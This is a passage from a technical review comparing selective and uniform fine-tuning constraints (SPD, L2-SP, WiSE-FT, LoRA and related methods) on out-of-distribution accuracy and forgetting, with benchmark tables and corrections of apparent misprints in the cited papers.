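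The L2-SP runs also show that reducing drift isn't enough to improve OOD accuracy. As drift fell from 0.59 to 0.34, OOD accuracy stayed near 41% and ID accuracy fell by a point. Stronger penalties lowered both, and at a drift of 0.03 the model classified only 27% of the clip art correctly. Tian and colleagues report a correlation of −0.96 between drift and OOD accuracy across the SPD runs, which they take as support for staying close to θ0, but less drift brought no such gain in the L2-SP runs.

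The sweep has no reported repeat runs, but it still gives a rough idea of the noise. Its four weakest L2-SP settings, including zero, hardly constrain the model and all end at a drift of 0.58 or 0.59, yet their OOD scores range from 40.6% to 41.7%. A one-point gap therefore means little, but a four-point gap is probably real. The SPD results support this, since all seven runs with λ of at least 0.9 scored between 44.0% and 45.8%.

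SPD is also easier to tune without OOD data. With λ set to the value that gave the best ID accuracy (on clip art), L2-SP scored 41.7% on OOD images, about the same as no constraint, while SPD scored 45.2%.

### Was the L2-SP baseline a fair one?

The L2-SP runs can't have followed the paper's printed update rule. At each step, that rule moves each weight a fraction λα of the way back to θ0. The learning rate α was 0.00002, so even at the strongest setting, λ = 0.1, the fraction is two millionths. Over 100,000 steps, which is probably more than the run took, this would remove less than a fifth of the drift, but the reported drift fell by 95%, from 0.59 to 0.03.

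A rule that used λ alone would fit the numbers better, because a pull of 10% per step keeps a model almost at its starting point. The penalty may instead have been in the loss, where Adam rescales it. Either way, the λ values reported for L2-SP can't guide the choice of λ in other projects. The comparison at equal drift is still valid because it relies on the measured drift.

If the experiment did leave out α, L2-SP may have been at a disadvantage. Training usually lowers the learning rate toward the end, which shrinks the steps that fit the task but not a constant pull toward θ0. Late in the run, the pull would then move the weights back toward θ0 because the task steps would be too small to offset it.

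The drift figures are probably averages over tensors, not distances for the whole model. CLIP's image encoder has about 86 million weights. If one Adam step moved every weight by 0.00002, the whole encoder would move by 0.19, so thousands of steps should normally take it well past 0.59. Two models with the same average can differ in which tensors moved and by how much.

A bigger gap in the experiment is that SPD differs from L2-SP in two ways, and no run changes just one of them. SPD applies the pull only when its gradient test triggers, and it scales the pull by the latest step's outward growth. Applying the scaled pull at every step, or at randomly chosen steps, would show how much the test itself contributes. Nguyen and colleagues ran a control of this kind with a random 0.1% of weights, which accounted for a good part of SAFT's gain. The clip-art sweep is therefore strong evidence that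 SPD beats L2-SP on this task, but much weaker evidence that choosing the right tensors is the reason.

### Six kinds of picture

In a broader test, Tian and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP separately on each of DomainNet's six domains, this time for 60 epochs, and tested each model on all six. The OOD figure in the table is the average over the five domains the model didn't train on.

| Fine-tuned on | ID: AdamW | ID: L2-SP | ID: SPD | OOD: AdamW | OOD: L2-SP | OOD: SPD |
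|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photos | 84.8% | 82.3% | 87.1% | 39.3% | 37.3% | 45.9% |
| Clip art | 79.9% | 79.7% | 81.4% | 36.4% | 36.5% | 41.4% |
| Paintings | 74.9% | 73.5% | 77.8% | 35.5% | 33.6% | 39.6% |
| Sketches | 72.3% | 71.1% | 74.0% | 34.3% | 35.8% | 39.4% |
| Doodles (Quickdraw) | 68.7% | 62.2% | 66.8% | 5.1% | 5.6% | 16.7% |
| Infographics | 52.7% | 53.3% | 56.4% | 34.5% | 34.9% | 40.8% |

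(The paper prints 36.9% as the OOD average for SPD on paintings, but the five scores behind it average 39.6%.)

SPD improved on AdamW's OOD accuracy in every row, by 4 to 12 points, and improved ID accuracy in five of the six. L2-SP changed OOD accuracy by at most two points in either direction and usually lowered ID accuracy. This comparison is less careful than the sweep because the drift isn't matched, with the L2-SP models ending at drifts of 0.67 to 0.77 and the SPD models at 0.36 to 0.58. Tian and colleagues don't report the L2-SP strength for these runs, so it's hard to know whether a better choice would have helped.

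Quickdraw, a set of simple line drawings, accounts for most of the exceptions. On Quickdraw, SPD's ID accuracy was 1.9 points lower than AdamW's, but SPD kept far more of the model's other abilities. CLIP recognised 3.1% of photos after ordinary fine-tuning on the drawings and 18.7% after SPD, which is still poor. When Quickdraw was the test set, SPD's advantage was smaller, and sometimes AdamW did better. After training on paintings, the SPD model classified 6.4% of the drawings correctly and the AdamW model 8.6%.

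Tian and colleagues suspect that CLIP saw few such drawings in pre-training. This makes sense, since keeping weights near θ0 can only preserve abilities that θ0 has. But their DomainNet results don't include CLIP before fine-tuning, so they can't show whether any model became better or worse than the original CLIP outside the domain it was fine-tuned on.

### ImageNet

The ImageNet results do include the original model. Tian and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet and tested it on four variants: ImageNet-V2 (newly collected, similar photos), ImageNet-A (photos chosen because they fool classifiers), ImageNet-R (renditions such as paintings and toys), and ImageNet-Sketch (drawings).

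| Method | ID | V2 | A | R | Sketch | OOD average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP before fine-tuning | 67.7% | 61.4% | 30.6% | 56.8% | 45.5% | 48.6% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 83.7% | 73.8% | 21.4% | 43.1% | 45.5% | 47.0% |
| L2-SP | 83.4% | 73.2% | 20.6% | 43.9% | 46.6% | 46.1% |
| FTP | 84.2% | 74.6% | 26.5% | 47.2% | 50.2% | 49.7% |
| SPD | 84.2% | 74.8% | 25.4% | 49.1% | 51.2% | 50.1% |
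| WiSE-FT | 80.9% | 72.5% | 33.2% | 63.3% | 54.2% | 55.8% |
| WiSE-FT applied to the SPD model | 81.7% | 73.3% | 34.4% | 63.7% | 54.6% | 56.5% |

SPD beat L2-SP by 4.1 points OOD and 0.8 points ID. L2-SP was no better than ordinary fine-tuning. The four scores listed for ordinary fine-tuning average 46.0%, but the paper's summary figure is 47.0%, so whether L2-SP was worse depends on which figure is misprinted. FTP came within half a point of SPD, which is too close to establish a winner given the noise in the clip-art sweep.

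SPD's OOD average is only 1.5 points higher than the original CLIP's, and all of the gain comes from V2 and Sketch. The SPD model is 5 points worse than the original CLIP on ImageNet-A and nearly 8 points worse on ImageNet-R. On these two sets, SPD therefore reduced the damage from fine-tuning but did not prevent it.

### Segmentation and an older network

L2-SP did much better on a task that involves labeling every pixel of an image. Tian and colleagues took a Swin-Tiny transformer pre-trained on a large version of ImageNet and fine-tuned it on PASCAL-Context. For the OOD tests, they added fog, blur, noise or extra brightness to the images, each at five levels of severity. The score is the mean intersection over union, which is the overlap between the predicted and true areas of a class divided by the total area they cover, averaged over classes.

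In a separate test in the DiGraP paper, Huang and colleagues took a ResNet-50 pre-trained on ImageNet without labels and fine-tuned it on DomainNet photos. They then tested it on sketches, paintings, infographics and clip art.

| Method | Segmentation: ID | Segmentation: OOD | ResNet-50: ID | ResNet-50: OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.0% | 44.0% | 82.0% | 34.5% |
| L2-SP | 73.5% | 56.7% | 81.5% | 36.2% |
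| LP-FT | not tested | not tested | 82.9% | 36.8% |
| TPGM | 72.6% | 57.0% | 82.7% | 36.9% |
| FTP | 73.8% | 58.5% | 82.2% | 37.6% |
| SPD | 74.3% | 60.1% | not tested | not tested |
| DiGraP | not tested | not tested | 82.2% | 38.0% |

In segmentation, SPD improved on ordinary fine-tuning by 16.1 points out of distribution and 8.2 points in distribution. L2-SP achieved most of that gain, improving by 12.7 and 7.4 points. TPGM, which sets a separate radius for each layer, did no better than L2-SP, which uses a single λ. SPD's lead over L2-SP was largest on noisy images, where it scored 44.2% against 39.1%.

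Ordinary fine-tuning did so poorly here, even on clean images, that it had probably overfitted, in which case almost any restraint helps. Lowering the learning rate for the earlier layers, for example, raised the OOD score to 54.5%. The penalty of Gouk and colleagues was an exception, scoring 66.2% and 43.6%, almost the same as no constraint. It seems to have been too weak to have any effect, so the result may reflect the settings more than the method.

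On the ResNet-50, L2-SP gained about half as much OOD accuracy as DiGraP (1.8 points against 3.5). DiGraP led FTP by 0.4 points, which is too small a difference to mean much without repeated runs. LP-FT had the best ID accuracy and matched TPGM on OOD accuracy.

These tests suggest that uniform L2-SP can get most of the benefit when ordinary fine-tuning badly overfits, but little or none when ordinary fine-tuning already fits the new task well. This roughly matches the earlier worked example, since a constant pull works best against movement that doesn't help with the task.

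### Seeds, settings and authorship

Tian and colleagues report one result per method in all these tests, with no spread over random seeds. For ImageNet and segmentation, they took the baselines' hyperparameters from earlier papers and tuned only SPD's λ themselves. Tuning on the exact set-up gives SPD an advantage, but only a slight one, because the baselines used the best settings those papers had found.

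Tian and colleagues were right to choose SPD's λ by ID accuracy, because choosing it by OOD results would make the reported OOD accuracy better than a real user could expect. For L2-SP, however, the same procedure tends to select a weak pull. In the clip-art sweep, ID accuracy peaked at a λ that barely changed the drift, so a baseline tuned this way may hardly constrain the model. The sweep suggests that a stronger pull wouldn't have helped on clip art. Tian and colleagues ran no such sweep for ImageNet, where L2-SP scored so close to ordinary fine-tuning that a weak pull is a plausible explanation.

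The results also come mostly from Zsolt Kira's laboratory at Georgia Tech, which developed all four rules. Its papers share training recipes and baseline settings, so a weak L2-SP baseline in one could carry over to the next. The criticism of uniform penalties does appear elsewhere. *Robustness Preserving Fine-tuning using Neuron Importance*, for example, proposes regularising each neuron according to its importance instead of applying one penalty to every parameter.

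### One mixing ratio for every weight

The best OOD scores on ImageNet come from a uniform method. WiSE-FT, which Mitchell Wortsman and colleagues introduced, fine-tunes a model as usual and then mixes the result with the original:

θ = (1 − a)θ0 + aθ_ft

Here θ_ft is the fine-tuned model and a is a number between 0 and 1. Each parameter's drift from its pre-trained value is multiplied by a, so with a = 0.5, every weight ends up halfway between its old and new values.

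WiSE-FT acts once, after training, and shrinks the weights' movement in all directions by the same factor. A single step of L2-SP's pull toward the pre-trained weights has the same form, but L2-SP applies it throughout training, which lets the weights keep most of their movement in directions where the loss rises steeply.

In the earlier example of a useful change and a shortcut, WiSE-FT with an equal mix of pre-trained and fine-tuned weights keeps half of each change and gives a test loss of 0.25, whichever direction is steeper. The best L2-SP penalty gave a loss of about 0.49 when the shortcut was steeper and 0.06 when the useful direction was steeper. WiSE-FT is therefore safer when nobody knows which direction is steeper, though a perfect selection would beat it in both cases.

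On ImageNet, WiSE-FT reached an OOD accuracy of 55.8%, nearly 6 points above SPD, but its ID accuracy was 3.3 points lower. (The paper reports 55.6% OOD, but the four scores average 55.8%.) On three of the four variants, the mixture beat both the original CLIP and the fine-tuned model. On ImageNet-R, the original got 56.8%, the fine-tuned model 43.1% and the mixture 63.3%. A likely reason is that the two models make different mistakes. If a model's outputs change roughly linearly as its weights move from θ0 to θ_ft, mixing the weights is similar to averaging the two models' outputs.

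The WiSE-FT result is the strongest counterexample to the claim that a uniform constraint is too blunt. For CLIP on ImageNet, its single mixing ratio gives better OOD accuracy than any of the selective methods in the table. The comparison is incomplete, because each mixing ratio gives a different balance between ID and OOD accuracy, and Tian and colleagues report only one point without stating its ratio. A full curve would show whether WiSE-FT still leads in OOD accuracy when it matches SPD's ID accuracy of 84.2%. It may not, since the ordinary fine-tuned model in the mixture has a lower ID accuracy than that.

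Unlike SPD, WiSE-FT requires an original model that can already do the new task, at least roughly. CLIP can do this without training examples for the task (zero-shot), because it classifies a picture by comparing it with written class names and so needs no new output layer. The ResNet-50 in the DiGraP test lacks this ability because its output layer starts from random numbers, so mixing the original and fine-tuned models would combine a trained output layer with a random one.

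Even a model with some zero-shot ability may be too weak for WiSE-FT to help. PaliGemma, which answers questions about images, scored 54.4% on a standard question set before fine-tuning and 86.3% after fine-tuning with LoRA. When Tian and colleagues mixed the weights from before and after fine-tuning, the score dropped to 71.4%. *FRAMES-VQA* (2025), from the same laboratory, also found WiSE-FT worse than ordinary fine-tuning on this kind of task. There, fine-tuning had improved both ID and OOD accuracy, so moving back toward the original weights lowered both.

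When Tian and colleagues applied WiSE-FT to both the SPD model and the ordinary fine-tuned model, the SPD model was 0.8 points more accurate on ID data and 0.7 points more accurate on OOD data. Before WiSE-FT, SPD had led by 3 to 4 OOD points, so WiSE-FT alone captured most of SPD's OOD gain. They didn't apply WiSE-FT to an L2-SP model, which would have shown whether the remaining gain depends on constraining only some parameters.

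### Later tests in the same laboratory

Chopra, Halbe and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Robustness*, tested SPD and TPGM again while developing a method that also resists adversarial attacks. They used a version of CLIP that splits each image into 32-by-32-pixel patches, and used the same preprocessing and training schedule for every method. They tested on ImageNet and its variants, and also on eight other datasets, on subjects such as cars and flowers, without training on them.

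| Method | ID | OOD average (V2, Sketch, R) | Hard photos (A and A-Plus) | Eight other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP before fine-tuning | 63.4% | 55.6% | 35.3% | 59.3% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 74.9% | 56.0% | 25.8% | 57.2% |
| WiSE-FT | 70.2% | 56.1% | 36.2% | 60.4% |
| TPGM | 74.1% | 56.9% | 35.6% | 58.2% |
| SPD | 73.7% | 56.6% | 34.8% | 58.0% |

SPD's advantage was much smaller here. It beat ordinary fine-tuning by 0.6 points on the OOD average but lost 1.2 points of ID accuracy. In Tian and colleagues' results on the same three variants, SPD led by about 4 points and had slightly better ID accuracy. TPGM, the oldest of the laboratory's methods, beat SPD in every column, by at most 0.8 points.

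The result is clearer on the hard photos, where ordinary fine-tuning lost nearly 10 points and SPD and TPGM prevented almost all of that loss. WiSE-FT did slightly better and was the only method in the table that improved on the original CLIP across the eight other datasets, but it lost 4.7 points of ID accuracy. Its OOD average is uncertain because the paper lists the same ImageNet-Sketch score, 43.34%, for WiSE-FT and ordinary fine-tuning, and one of the two may be a copying error.

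Chopra and colleagues compared selective methods only with WiSE-FT and unconstrained fine-tuning, not with L2-SP. They argue that drift predicts the loss of accuracy on the eight other datasets, and report a correlation of −0.82 across methods. They say methods that moved the weights by more than 30% of their original size lost over 15% of their accuracy. But in their own results, ordinary fine-tuning moved the weights by 38% and lost only 2.1 points. The large losses came from methods that trained on attacked images, which changes much more than the distance from θ0.

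A paper on robot control from the same laboratory criticises SPD itself for being too uniform. In the MAPS paper, Huang and colleagues note that SPD still has a single λ for the whole model, so every part tends to drift by a similar amount. They compared three approaches on a set of simulated robot tasks:

- Ordinary fine-tuning succeeded in 13.5% of ID attempts and 8.9% of OOD attempts.
- Projection toward θ0 with a single strength raised this to 26.5% and 13.6%.
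- Freezing one of the two image encoders, DINOv2, and training everything else raised it to 30.5% and 33.6%.

The frozen encoder supplies depth and shape information that the robot data are too narrow to teach. In this test, a fixed choice of which parameters to constrain, based on knowledge of the model, beat a method that chooses during training. But the right choice depended on the task. Freezing the early language layers reduced success on the ID tasks to zero. On LIBERO, another set of robot tasks, freezing those layers gave the highest OOD success rate of any configuration, though this was only 4.5%.

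## How do selective constraints relate to LoRA and other parameter-efficient methods?

Parameter-efficient fine-tuning also freezes one part of a network and trains the rest, the approach that worked best in the robot tests. These methods freeze nearly all the pre-trained weights and train a small number of parameters, mainly to save memory. They also limit how a model can change, so they are an alternative to penalties such as L2-SP and SPD, and can be combined with them.

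### What the methods train

LoRA replaces a weight matrix W0 with

W = W0 + sBA

LoRA keeps W0 and the scale s fixed and trains a short, wide matrix A and a tall, narrow matrix B. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, W0 has 16.8 million weights. At rank 16, A has 16 rows and B has 16 columns, so LoRA trains 16 × 4,096 + 4,096 × 16 = 131,072 numbers, which is 0.8% as many. A usually starts as random noise and B as zeros, so BA is zero and the model starts exactly at θ0.

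The rank is the number of independent ways the layer can change. A turns each input into 16 numbers, and B uses them to mix 16 fixed patterns. The layer adds this mixture to its old output.

An adapter is a small extra network that sits after a layer (a series adapter) or beside it (a parallel adapter). It compresses its input to a few numbers, applies a nonlinear function and expands the result. If it compresses the input to 16 numbers, it has about as many weights as rank-16 LoRA. A parallel adapter without the nonlinear function would be LoRA.

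BitFit trains only the biases, the constants that a layer adds to its outputs. The example layer has 4,096 of them, and changing them shifts its output by the same amount for every input. Some language models, including LLaMA, have no biases to train.

### Which weights, how many directions and how far

Freezing a weight is the limit of penalising its movement more and more strongly. In the earlier worked example, a weight that the new task would move by 1 moves by h/(h + λ). When h is 1, the weight moves by 0.1 for a λ of 9 and 0.001 for a λ of 999, and the movement approaches zero as λ grows. Bias-only tuning is therefore L2-SP with an infinite λ on the weights and a λ of zero on the biases.

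LoRA fits this description less neatly. It keeps W0 frozen, but the network computes with W0 + sBA, and even a rank-1 addition can change all 16.8 million entries. LoRA selects directions instead of individual weights, acting like a penalty that is zero for any change of rank 16 or less and infinite for any change of higher rank.

The size of the change stays unlimited, since multiplying B by 100 makes the drift 100 times larger and leaves the rank the same.

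| Method | What trains in the example layer | Directions open to change | Limit on distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2-SP | all 16.8 million weights | all | a constant pull |
| Projection | all 16.8 million weights | all | a fixed radius |
| SPD | all 16.8 million weights | all | a pull at some steps |
| LoRA, rank 16 | 131,072 new weights | 16 | none |
| Adapter, width 16 | about 131,072 new weights | 16 | none |
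| Bias-only | 4,096 biases | all, but the same shift for every input | none |

In Tian and colleagues' segmentation test, an adapter scored 71.9% in-distribution (ID) and 56.5% out-of-distribution (OOD), while bias-only tuning scored 70.3% and 52.6%. Both did far better than ordinary fine-tuning. The adapter matched L2-SP's OOD score but fit the new task slightly less well. SPD outperformed all of these methods.

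### Adding a pull toward the pre-trained weights

With LoRA, the change from the pre-trained matrix is sBA, so a pull toward θ0 should pull BA toward zero. Tian et al. and Huang et al. both treat L2-SP under LoRA as equivalent to AdamW's ordinary weight decay. This is only roughly true, because weight decay shrinks A and B separately.

*GPart* (2026) states the relation as a chain of inequalities:

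‖BA‖ ≤ ‖B‖‖A‖ ≤ ½(‖A‖² + ‖B‖²)

Weight decay on the factors limits the right-hand side, which is only an upper bound on the size of the change. For example, if A and B are single numbers, B = 10 and A = 0.1 give the same product as B = 1 and A = 1, but the right-hand side is about 50 for the first pair and 1 for the second.

Training can reduce the penalty by balancing the factors. For a given product x = ab, ½(a² + b²) is smallest when a and b are equally large, where it equals |x|. For matrices, *LoRA Training Provably Converges to a Low-Rank Global Minimum or It Fails* (2025) explains that the minimum is the nuclear norm of the product, the sum of its singular values. (A singular value is how much a matrix stretches inputs along one of its independent directions.) Decay on the factors penalises the singular values themselves, while L2-SP penalises their squares.

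The difference matters for the earlier example of a useful change and a shortcut. If each is a separate singular direction, decay on the factors minimises (h/2)(d − 1)² + λd, which gives

d = 1 − λ/h

or zero if λ is larger than h. With λ at 0.1, a steep direction with a curvature of 1 keeps 0.9 of its movement, about the same as under L2-SP. A shallow direction with a curvature of 0.1 keeps none, whereas L2-SP left it half. When the shortcut is the steeper direction, the test loss rises to about 0.9, compared with 0.54 for L2-SP and 0.50 for no penalty. When the useful direction is steeper, it falls to 0.005, compared with 0.13 for L2-SP. Decaying the factors therefore makes a uniform penalty better where it already worked and worse where it failed.

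Real training shows the same tendency. In *Mirror, Mirror of the Flow* (2025), stronger weight decay on LoRA in GPT-2, a small language model, lowered the ratio of the nuclear norm to the L2 norm, a sign that the change was concentrated in fewer directions. Penalising the product directly can work better than decaying each factor. In *Initialization and Regularization of Factorized Neural Layers* (2021), it produced better image networks, though those networks were trained from scratch.

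At common settings, this may hardly matter. The LoRA runs on visual questions, described below, used a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 0.0001. At those settings, weight decay shrinks each weight by one ten-millionth per step, or about 1% over 100,000 steps. Both papers count these runs as L2-SP, but the runs are almost unconstrained, so they can't show how a well-tuned uniform constraint would perform with LoRA.

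### SPD on the two factors

With LoRA, SPD pulls A and B individually toward zero.

SPD's test triggers for both of LoRA's factors, A and B, at the same steps where it would trigger for the full matrix W. If G is the loss gradient with respect to W, the gradient is sGAᵀ for B and sBᵀG for A. The inner product of each factor with its own gradient is then G·(sBA), which equals G·(W − W0), the quantity SPD would compute for W.

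The strength of the pull does change. SPD counteracts growth in ‖A‖ and ‖B‖, but the product can grow while both norms stay fixed. Suppose the rank is 2, A produces nonzero output only in the first of its two components, and B uses only the second, so their product is zero. If A rotates so that its output is in the second component instead, the product becomes nonzero and the layer changes, though neither norm has grown.

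Tian and colleagues tested SPD on LLaMA models, using a training set that combines eight commonsense benchmarks. The table gives the average accuracy on those benchmarks.

| Method | Model | AdamW | SPD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Series adapter | LLaMA 7B | 70.8% | 76.1% |
| Parallel adapter | LLaMA 7B | 72.3% | 76.5% |
| LoRA | LLaMA 7B | 74.7% | 77.8% |
| LoRA | LLaMA 13B | 80.5% | 82.2% |

The gains of 2 to 5 points look consistent, but Tian and colleagues copied the AdamW scores from an earlier paper. They ran SPD with that paper's code and settings and tuned only λ. Without a run of their own at λ = 0, we can't tell how much of the gain comes from SPD rather than from differences in software or evaluation.

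HellaSwag, a benchmark that asks for the most plausible continuation of a scene, accounts for about a third of the gain on the 7B model. On the 13B model, the paper lists HellaSwag scores of 80.5% for AdamW and 92.0% for SPD, but the AdamW score is probably a misprint for 90.5%. The eight listed AdamW scores average 79.2%, while the paper's summary gives an average of 80.5%, and a HellaSwag score of 90.5% would remove this discrepancy. SPD's gain on HellaSwag would then be 1.5 points instead of 11.5.

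These are also all ID results, since the models trained on data from the same benchmarks.

### Answering questions about pictures

Both papers also fine-tuned PaliGemma with rank-8 LoRA on VQAv2, a large set of questions about photographs. They tested the model on six variants of VQAv2, some with reworded questions or edited pictures, and on three datasets from other sources. Those three include questions about text in the picture and questions that need outside knowledge.

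| Method | ID | Six variants of VQAv2 | Three distant datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 54.4% | 45.7% | 20.1% |
| LoRA with AdamW | 86.3% | 75.1% | 37.8% |
| LoRA with FTP | 81.8% | 72.3% | 42.0% |
| LoRA with DiGraP | 87.4% | 75.9% | 38.8% |
| LoRA with SPD | 87.4% | 75.9% | 38.9% |

(Tian and colleagues print no averages for SPD, so the table shows the means of its individual scores.)

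SPD and DiGraP are tied, and each improves on plain LoRA by about one point, much less than their gains in image classification. Plain LoRA had already raised accuracy on all of these datasets, so there was little damage to prevent.

Even at κ = 0, its weakest setting, FTP lost 4.5 points of ID accuracy but gained 4.2 points on the distant datasets. Huang and colleagues do not explain this. The original model did poorly on those datasets, so the gain can't come simply from preserving its answers. Perhaps a model that fits VQAv2 less closely also learns fewer patterns specific to that dataset.

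The advantage didn't carry over to LLaVA-7B, which Huang and colleagues fine-tuned on a tenth of VQAv2. There FTP scored 26.2% on the distant datasets, compared with 28.7% for plain LoRA and 29.5% for DiGraP, and its ID accuracy was again 4.5 points lower than plain LoRA's.

Huang and colleagues also turned DomainNet into a question task by asking "What is in the image?" and trained on photos. FTP lost 5 points of ID accuracy with PaliGemma and 8 with LLaVA, while DiGraP improved OOD accuracy by 1.6 and 0.5 points, respectively. The evidence that FTP trades ID accuracy for accuracy on distant data therefore comes from only one model and one task.

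### Does LoRA forget less because it learns less?

LoRA's reputation for protecting old abilities comes largely from *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman, Portes and colleagues, 2024). They trained Llama 2 7B on code or mathematics, using either billions of tokens of raw text or about 100,000 question-answer pairs. To measure forgetting, they averaged the model's accuracy on three benchmarks of commonsense and school science. The table shows the best score on the new task and a measurement of the old abilities from late in training.

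| Training data | New task: LoRA, rank 256 | New task: full fine-tuning | Old abilities: LoRA, rank 256 | Old abilities: full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code, raw text | 22.4% | 26.3% | 61.7% | 54.5% |
| Mathematics, raw text | 20.3% | 29.3% | 61.6% | 61.3% |
| Mathematics, questions | 63.4% | 64.2% | 56.7% | 55.9% |

The paper's title describes the results on raw code well. On raw mathematics, LoRA learned much less and forgot about as much.

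Biderman and colleagues consider it trivial that a model that changes less forgets less, and ask whether LoRA still forgets less when it learns a new task as well as full fine-tuning does. On code questions, rank-256 LoRA matched full fine-tuning on the new task (49.8% against 49.7%) and kept more of the old abilities. On mathematics, full fine-tuning offered the better trade-off between learning and forgetting.

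They also tried weight decay and dropout, neither of which reduced forgetting. But their weight decay pulled the weights toward zero, at strengths of at most 0.0001, so the comparison doesn't test a pull toward θ0.

Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, compared the singular directions of each weight matrix before and after fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning mostly made small adjustments to the existing directions, while LoRA added strong new ones that resembled none of the originals. They call these new directions intruder dimensions.

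LoRA forgot less than full fine-tuning in most tests, even when the two were equally accurate on the new task. At high learning rates, though, LoRA developed many intruder dimensions and forgot more than full fine-tuning did. One would expect this if LoRA limits the rank of a change to the weights but not its size.

Shuttleworth and colleagues then shrank the strongest intruder dimension in each matrix after training. In one mathematics model, reducing these dimensions to 30% of their strength lowered test accuracy by 0.1% and removed a third of the forgetting. Shrinking ordinary directions of similar strength increased forgetting. The procedure resembles a selective WiSE-FT, since it shrinks only the part of the change that causes forgetting.

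Training on several tasks in sequence gives conflicting results. Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa, a language model for classifying text, on six tasks, merging each LoRA addition into the weights before starting the next. LoRA lost accuracy on earlier tasks faster than full fine-tuning, and the loss was fastest at the lowest ranks.

*Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports the opposite for a similar model, BERT, with average forgetting of 19.9% for full fine-tuning and 0.6% for LoRA. But full fine-tuning finished with the higher average accuracy, 64.5% against 59.5%, so LoRA must have learned the tasks much less well in the first place. That explains much of why it forgot less in this experiment.

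### When LoRA matches full fine-tuning

The trade-off matters less if LoRA can learn a task fully. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) found that it usually can when the dataset does not exceed its capacity. The experiments used ranks from 1 to 512 on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models, with the learning rate tuned for every setting. On typical instruction and reasoning datasets, high-rank LoRA learned as fast as full fine-tuning and ended with a similar loss. Low-rank runs followed the same loss curve until they ran out of capacity.

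Two settings mattered a lot. The best learning rate for LoRA was about ten times that for full fine-tuning, and LoRA had to cover the feed-forward layers as well as the attention layers. Attention-only LoRA did worse even with the same number of trainable parameters. Choosing which layers get LoRA is therefore a selection rule applied before training.

In reinforcement learning, where the model tries problems and receives a reward for correct answers, even rank-1 LoRA was enough. Thinking Machines explain this by comparing the amount of information training provides with the number of LoRA parameters. Training on 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each provides at most about 320,000 bits if each attempt gives one bit, while rank-1 LoRA on Llama 3.1 8B has 3 million parameters.

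Later work adds qualifications. *Structure Over Scale* (2026) found that high-rank LoRA could collapse during reinforcement learning. It attributes the collapse to the combination of batch size, training length and learning-rate schedule, and finds no universal rank at which LoRA fails. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) notes that earlier reports of LoRA matching full fine-tuning often chose the best checkpoint and reported its score on the same data. It also reports that LoRA averaged about 2 points below full fine-tuning across more than 100 tasks on one older model.

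None of this shows that LoRA protects old abilities when it matches full fine-tuning. Thinking Machines mainly measured loss and reward on the new task. The results of Biderman and colleagues suggest that the protection weakens as the rank rises, and *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) describes high-rank updates as increasingly similar to full fine-tuning.

### Combining LoRA with importance weights

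Like SPD, FTP and DiGraP, LoRA's low-rank constraint is limited by using no information about the model's old abilities. A shortcut, such as responding to grassy backgrounds, may need only one direction in a layer, and LoRA can learn it as easily as a useful change.

In *Mitigating Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation*, Sliwa, Schneider and colleagues (2025) present LaLoRA, which applies EWC to LoRA's A and B matrices and estimates the Fisher information from a few batches of commonsense questions. They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on school mathematics with rank-16 LoRA, and tested its old abilities on the same three benchmarks that supplied the commonsense questions.

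| Method | Old abilities | New task |
|---|---|---|
| Plain LoRA | 60.9% | 24.8% |
| Uniform penalty, tuned to retain | 65.7% | 18.4% |
| LaLoRA, tuned to retain | 64.9% | 24.0% |
| Uniform penalty, tuned to learn | 63.3% | 24.8% |
| LaLoRA, tuned to learn | 63.5% | 25.3% |

When Sliwa and colleagues tuned for retention, the importance weights helped a lot. The uniform penalty lost 6.4 points on the new task, while LaLoRA lost 0.8 and kept almost as much of the old abilities. When they tuned for learning, the two methods were nearly tied, and both kept over 2 points more of the old abilities than plain LoRA without doing worse on the new task. Scores on the new task varied by 1 to 4 points between random seeds, so small gaps there mean little.

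Some of LaLoRA's advantage over the uniform penalty could also come from leaving A free, rather than from its estimates of which weights matter. B starts at zero, and the gradient for A is sBᵀG, so every weight in A has a gradient of exactly zero when LaLoRA measures importance. As the method is written, it therefore penalises only B, whereas the uniform penalty applies to both matrices. Testing a uniform penalty on B alone would show how much of the advantage comes from freeing A.

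## Do selective constraints reduce forgetting in language models?

Most tests of SPD and LaLoRA come from the methods' own designers. Scholz and colleagues compared eleven methods for reducing forgetting, none of which they designed. They used each method while training Llama models to translate, then measured how much of its earlier ability each model kept.

### The translation experiment

In the first stage, they trained Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, a small model that already follows written instructions, on a million sentence pairs. They tried 95 configurations in all, with separate runs for translating Amharic, Arabic and Spanish into English. In the second stage, they slightly adjusted the best settings and used them to train the larger Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to translate in both directions between English and either Spanish or Arabic.

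They scored translations with COMET, a trained model that compares each translation with a human one. They measured general ability by averaging scores on eight benchmarks of maths, coding, reading, science, truthfulness and instruction following.

Four of the methods use Tülu 3, a public collection of about 900,000 instructions with answers. EWC and a variant of it use a sample of Tülu, often only 10,000 examples, to estimate how much each weight matters. Data mixing adds Tülu examples to the translation data. Merging averages the weights of the translation model with those of a copy trained on Tülu. SPD, LoRA and freezing the bottom layers use no old data. The other four methods work on the model's outputs, for example by penalising changes to its predictions on the translation data.

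The eight benchmarks come from the Tülu 3 project's test suite. Scholz and colleagues removed the Tülu examples that overlapped with the instruction-following benchmark, but the remaining match in subject matter probably still favours the methods that use Tülu.

### Results on the small model

| Method | Amharic: general | Amharic: COMET | Arabic: general | Arabic: COMET | Spanish: general | Spanish: COMET |
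|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 44.9 | 45.6 | 44.9 | 75.8 | 44.9 | 81.3 |
| Standard fine-tuning | 38.6 | 71.5 | 36.8 | 84.3 | 37.9 | 86.2 |
| EWC | 42.4 | 70.9 | 44.0 | 83.3 | 44.2 | 85.9 |
| Merging | 41.8 | 70.5 | 42.8 | 83.1 | 42.2 | 85.7 |
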